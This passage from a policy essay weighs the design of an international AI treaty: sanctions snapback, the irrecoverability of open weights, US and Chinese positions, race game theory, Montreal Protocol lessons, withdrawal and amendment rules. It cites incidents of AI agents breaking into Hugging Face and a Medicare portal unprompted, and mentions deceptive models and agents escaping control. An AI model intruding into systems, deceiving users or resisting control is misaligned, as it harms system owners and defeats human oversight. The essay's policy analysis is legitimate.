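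Around 2010 a cyberweapon called Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. Sanctions achieved more, because the loss of oil income helped bring Iran to a deal in 2015. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, and the time it would have needed to produce enough for a bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. In 2018 the United States left the deal and restored sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

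The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and nine days later the United States also bombed nuclear sites. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. They also left the world knowing much less about the programme, because Iran then kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. The agency could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

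UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 under an unusual rule in the 2015 arrangement. If a participant complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but could not veto the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered the rule in August. Russia and China could not stop it, but their refusal to recognise the result weakened the sanctions, and Iran did not reopen the bombed sites to inspectors. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, the agency still could not verify where the uranium was.

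An AI treaty could use the reversed veto. For instance, a halt to chip sales could begin 30 days after inspectors report a violation unless the council votes to cancel it. The United States and China both accepted such a rule for Iran. Accepting one that could apply to themselves would be harder, but unless they did, the treaty would again be enforced strictly only against weaker countries.

### Why published weights can't be recalled

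Every measure described so far assumes that the violator still has something it can stop or hand over. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can switch the model off for all its customers at once, correct it, or read its logs. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them has a complete copy that runs without further contact with the company. The company can't switch these copies off remotely and has no logs of what they do.

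Deleting the original weights of a model doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and regulators persuade 99.9 per cent of them to delete it, ten copies remain, and anyone who has one can replace all the deleted copies within hours. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model. Someone posted them publicly about a week later, and they continued to circulate despite Meta's requests to take them down.

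If in mid-July OpenAI had published the model behind the agent in the Medicare incident, it would have discovered the breach about four weeks too late to withdraw the model. Even under a reporting rule, a perfect report on 11 August could only have warned potential victims. A treaty could require developers to run a new model only on their own servers for a period before publishing it, but that period would have to be longer than the time they take to notice what the model has been doing. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the June breach.

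The benefits of open weights don't justify publishing a model that has been caught breaking into other people's computers, because if the fix fails, the developer can't correct every copy. There are still good reasons not to ban open weights in general. Outsiders can study an open model without the developer's permission, and a country that uses one doesn't depend on a foreign company's goodwill. Publishing a model also adds little danger if equally capable ones are already available to download.

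## Getting states to join and to stay

These penalties and deadlines bind only states that join the treaty. In early December 2026, the United States opposed any international body with power over AI, while China was open to oversight within the United Nations.

### Where governments stand

The United States rejected global governance of AI before the summer's incidents. In February Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in India that his government "totally" rejected it (The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*). He repeated this at the Security Council on 23 September, arguing that the United States had already acted to keep development safe, so there was "not a reason to pause" (News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026). He said each country should legislate for its own people. A day earlier, President Trump had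 told the General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and that whoever won at superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, would win overall (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*).

This leaves a little room for a treaty. The sample clause also relies on each country to legislate for its own companies and requires no global regulator to license models. Kratsios would presumably object to foreign inspectors, but perhaps less to an exchange of test methods. The administration also signs international texts on AI when they serve its aims. In November, it and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. Three of those partners, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had also endorsed the call for control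 of frontier AI that Finland and Norway launched in September.

*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that China called for shared global governance at the same Security Council session. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. In November 2024, Xi Jinping also agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But China risks little by supporting UN oversight while the United States blocks it. China was also not among the first signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call, which asks UN members to consider an institution of this kind.

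The text of that call, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatures, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Reports of how many countries signed at the launch differ. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman*, relying on Politico, gave 22 states, and Stanciuc gave 21 countries and the Commission. By 28 October the total had passed 30 states, according to Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate*.

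Besides testing and a possible new institution, the call asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. Its two sponsors prefer different places for the institution. DCNews reports that President Stubb of Finland would like a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody refuses merely because the UN is involved. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, sees the G7 and Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 as more focused forums.

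The two leaders held an online meeting on 28 October, after which experts from interested states were to study possible international mechanisms (Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested starting with a pilot in which countries share reports of AI failures and near misses, as aviation does. He said this would "build confidence before moving towards a wider framework" (The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*). The pilot would also require participants to agree on what an AI incident is.

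On 9 November a smaller group signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The signatories were Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten companies, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Libnanews notes that the French announcement contains no timetable or sanctions, so this too is a declaration.

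Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December. His government will need diplomacy because the United States, which hosts that meeting, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

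### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

According to a White House fact sheet published after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the two countries committed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

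The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal would not clearly have qualified, because neither obviously threatened China's security. A nuclear safety rule would be a better model. Under a 1986 convention, a state must promptly notify others of an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The AI version could require a warning whenever a system has entered, or may have entered, computers in another country without permission.

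Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than the fact sheet in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. His speech binds neither government, but if they did compare test methods, they could start to agree on how to choose test situations and grade false statements. Any treaty with a permitted rate would need agreement on both.

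A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined the American defence secretary's request for a call.

### Why two countries might race

Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to hold back their most dangerous AI work. The table shows how much A values each outcome. B's values are the same with the roles reversed.

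| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 8 | 0 |
| **A races** | 6 | 3 |

Both prefer joint restraint, worth 8, to a joint race, worth 3. Racing alone brings only 6, because even the winner might lose control of its system. But a country that holds back alone gets nothing, so each has to guess what the other will do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back is better for A when

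8q > 6q + 3(1 − q),

which means q must exceed 0.6. If each government is only 50 per cent sure of the other, both will race, although both would rather not.

Verification makes trust less important. Suppose each country has a probability d of noticing that the other is racing early enough to catch up, in which case both race and both get 3. Holding back is then worth 8q + 3d(1 − q) to A, and racing is worth (6 − 3d)q + 3(1 − q). The confidence A needs falls to

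q > 0.6(1 − d).

With a 50 per cent chance of noticing in time, A needs to be only 30 per cent sure of B.

Some governments may prefer racing alone to joint restraint because they expect a lasting advantage over their rival. If A values racing alone at 10 instead of 6, it will race even when it is certain that B will hold back, unless detection is likely enough. A gains 2 by cheating if B doesn't notice and loses 5 if B does, so by the formula from the discussion of penalties, the probability of detection must be above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

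| Chance of noticing a race in time | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 6 | Confidence needed if it is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | Holding back never pays |
| 25% | 45% | Holding back never pays |
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 75% | 15% | 19% |
| 90% | 6% | 7% |

Good monitoring can offset a strong temptation to break the agreement, but only up to a point. It must catch violations early, because a country that kept to the limits can't catch up if it finds out late.

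A warning agreement can help without requiring either country to hold back. Each promises to tell the other before it starts a training run above an agreed size. A government that trusts those warnings can wait, since it will hear about a race in time to join it. The agreement mainly prevents races that begin because one side misreads the other, since a government that means to cheat won't send the warning. Bessent said the dialogue had a similar purpose, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

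The example so far treats the countries as equals. Suppose instead that A is well ahead and expects 9 from a joint race, while B expects 1, and both still value joint restraint at 8. A will refuse to hold back. But B gains 7 from restraint, so it can offer A something worth 3, which leaves A with 11 and B with 5. Trump's claim to lead "by a lot" suggests that he sees the United States as country A. The payment could be lower tariffs or secure supplies of minerals, and the two governments are already discussing tariff cuts on 30 billion dollars of goods in each direction. B should pay in instalments that depend on inspections, because otherwise A could take the payment and then race.

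### How the Montreal Protocol gained every country

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It made joining affordable for countries and imposed high costs on those that stayed out. Twenty-four countries signed it at the start, and by 2009 every UN member had joined.

Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members within a year of its entry into force, and they later stopped exporting to them. They also banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member shrank the market left to non-members. Non-members that could show they met the protocol's limits could keep trading, which made the ban easier to defend as protection for the ozone layer. The parties considered a similar ban on goods made with the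 chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that it wasn't feasible. A ban on goods made with the help of uncertified AI models would face the same problem.

A ban on trade with non-members does little if only a few small countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol therefore took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered, had ratified it. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by states that hold two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But the United States holds 75 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers, according to estimates cited by the UN scientific panel, so it could block the treaty alone under this rule. Middle powers that want to start before the United States joins would need a lower threshold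 and would have to accept a weaker trade ban.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals ten more years to meet each deadline. India and China still stayed out at first, since they saw no reason to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. It started with 160 million dollars for three years, and the members promised another 80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

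For AI, a fund could pay for testing institutes, regulators' salaries and contact points staffed at night. Extra time to comply makes sense for expensive duties, such as running 30,000 test conversations. It makes less sense for keeping a working stop mechanism, because an agent that escapes in a poor country can do as much damage abroad as one that escapes in California.

The ozone problem was easier in several ways. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. American officials calculated that the United States would gain far more than it paid even if no other country acted, and the Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to none. No government thought it could dominate its rivals by releasing more CFCs. Cheating also left evidence in the air, whereas a deceptive model leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions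 of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

### What a veto did to the autonomous-weapons talks

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The talks began in 2014, and in 2019 the members endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. At the convention's 2021 review conference, many states wanted to negotiate binding rules, but others, including Russia, India and the United States, would not agree. In March 2022, Russia objected to the agenda of the expert group on these weapons, and the group had to meet informally. In 2023 the members told the group to formulate the elements of a possible instrument "without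 prejudging its nature". The group was to report to the next review conference, in November 2026.

Outside that forum, work on the same subject has overwhelming support. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and any one of them could have blocked it under a consensus rule.

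Campaigners against landmines and cluster bombs could not get bans through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state can veto a decision. Sympathetic governments negotiated separate treaties, finished in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Leaving a blocked forum therefore produces a treaty, and perhaps some stigma for states that ignore it, but does not bring in the countries that matter most. States that start AI talks should settle the voting rule before the first meeting, because afterwards any state that benefits from a veto will use it to block changes to the rule.

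### Ways to begin

The quickest start might be an agreement between the United States and China alone. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the text of a partial nuclear test ban in less than two weeks, and about 100 countries had signed by the time it took effect that October. But those three governments had already been negotiating for years and had dropped the part they couldn't verify. The US government now rejects international control of AI altogether, so for now the two countries could agree at most on the incident channel and an exchange of test methods.

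Middle powers can start without the United States or China, using access to their combined market as leverage. Their rules would be weaker without the two leaders, but Washington and Beijing could later adopt a text that regulators had already tried. British and Norwegian ministers agreed on 12 November to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

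Another possibility is a framework convention, which contains general duties and leaves the strict ones to later protocols that states join separately. The 1985 ozone convention required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol, which did, followed 30 months later. The 1992 UN climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol after five years, but the United States never ratified the protocol and it set no limit on China's emissions. For AI, the convention could contain the definitions, the contact points and a duty to report incidents. A first protocol could cover stop orders and oversight records, and a second could cover the rate of misleading statements to users, which will take longer to agree on. The danger is that governments sign the convention, take the credit and join none of the protocols. The Council of Europe's AI convention has had one ratification in two years,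 which suggests that some governments won't even ratify the convention.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty on superintelligence starts with the United States and China and introduces its measures in stages. Staging is sensible for any AI treaty, provided that monitoring comes before restraint. In the two-country example, a government that can't see what its rival is doing needs to be 60 per cent sure that the rival will hold back, and few officials in Washington or Beijing are. If both sides first register their chips and practise sending warnings, each takes a smaller risk when it later agrees to hold back. The draft's low cap on training makes agreement harder because it is difficult to verify and requires a large sacrifice. States would have to give up less under a treaty limited to deception and resistance to control.

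These routes are compatible. The most promising course at present is probably for the middle powers to write a framework convention and try out its tests while the United States and China develop their channel. The convention should let those two countries join later on the same terms as everyone else, though they will certainly ask for more votes.

### Objections to a treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union kept to arms agreements they could check, such as the limits on long-range missiles. But the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the ban, which gives some support to the many sceptics who think governments would sign an AI treaty to look responsible and break it when it became inconvenient. This record is another reason to limit a treaty to duties that inspectors can verify.

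Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, told the Swiss financial site cash.ch, in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology. He argues that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws now and threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions. Governments should use the laws they have, and a treaty doesn't prevent prosecutors from acting in the meantime. But neither hacking law nor the AI Act fits an unreleased agent that breaks into a system without being told to.

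Another common view is that states will agree only after a disaster. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence for this, because they produced declarations and a channel but no binding rule. But a disaster helps only if a text is ready to sign. Governments adopted the convention on notifying nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded. They could move that fast partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the same subject the year before, though few governments had shown much interest in them. Drafting an AI text now is therefore worthwhile even if nobody ratifies it until after a disaster. However, frightened governments may adopt whatever text is available, including powers they would normally refuse.

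One such power is surveillance. To detect forbidden AI, a government might want to know who owns chips, what they compute and what people say to chatbots, and an authoritarian government could use the treaty as an excuse to collect this information. Kratsios appealed to a related concern when he spoke of "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear". A treaty can reduce this danger by monitoring only large computing sites, letting protected chips report totals instead of conversations, and forbidding governments to use the data for anything else. A state that already spies on its citizens may ignore that last rule, but it doesn't need an AI treaty to spy, and the treaty should at least not give it a new reason to.

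Small companies also have reason to be suspicious, because rules often protect the firms that can afford them. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for regulation, and both signed the Paris call. A start-up with no revenue could not easily pay for a safety case, and a licence to build powerful AI would be very valuable to the few firms that held one. But a rule isn't necessarily bad because a company profits from it. DuPont's interest in selling substitutes helped the ozone treaty succeed. The sample clause doesn't require a licence. Triggers based on the number of users and amount of computation would exempt most small firms from its expensive duties, and the treaty's fund could pay for the others' tests. If the treaty also caps training, the objection is much harder to answer, because the companies that already own the best models would face no new rivals.

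### Leaving

States can usually withdraw from treaties, and few governments would join one they could never leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. The Montreal Protocol makes a state wait four years after its duties begin and then give a year's notice.

Three months' notice of withdrawal is too short for AI. A large cluster can complete a forbidden training run in a few weeks, so a state could prepare during the notice period and start the run on the day it left. A year would give the other members the kind of warning described in the two-country example, but a much longer period would deter countries from joining. Inspections should continue throughout the notice period, and a departing state should immediately lose access to chips from other members.

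A good clause won't keep a treaty member that feels threatened by a rival outside the treaty. Between late 2025 and early 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty because they feared an attack from Russia, which had never joined. Finland, now a sponsor of the call for control of AI, had been a member for 14 years. Middle powers that restrain their own AI companies could one day face the same choice about the United States or China. Rather than lose them altogether, an AI treaty could let members suspend a particular duty, openly and under inspection, when the inspectorate confirms that an outsider has exceeded a stated limit.

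### Changing the limits

A limit on the rate of misleading statements that is strict in 2027 may be lax by 2030. If every parliament had to ratify each change, the treaty would always be several years behind.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can change it by amendment or by adjustment. An amendment, for example to add a new group of chemicals, binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment changes the amount or date for a chemical the protocol already controls, and it binds every member six months after formal notice, without ratification. If members try and fail to reach consensus on an adjustment, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. In 1987 they agreed to halve consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. By 1992 they had tightened this limit twice, and developed countries had to stop almost all use by 1996.

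An AI treaty could let its parties change the permitted rate, the test situations, the grading rules and the reporting deadlines by adjustment. New prohibitions, such as a cap on training, would need an amendment. Adjustments could require a double majority, one among the states that host frontier developers and one among the states that mostly use their systems, so neither group could impose a change on the other. If only the United States and China counted as hosts, each would have a veto, because a majority of two requires both. The definition of a host should therefore include countries that make essential chips or equipment, such as the Netherlands and South Korea.

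Americans may object that this lets foreigners change American law. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. In July 2025 the US government rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations that would have bound it if it had not objected by a deadline. A legislature can meet much of this concern by setting in advance the range of limits its regulator may apply. Congress could authorise the regulator to apply any internationally agreed limit between one misleading statement in 1,000 conversations and one in 100,000, while a stricter limit would need new approval from Congress.
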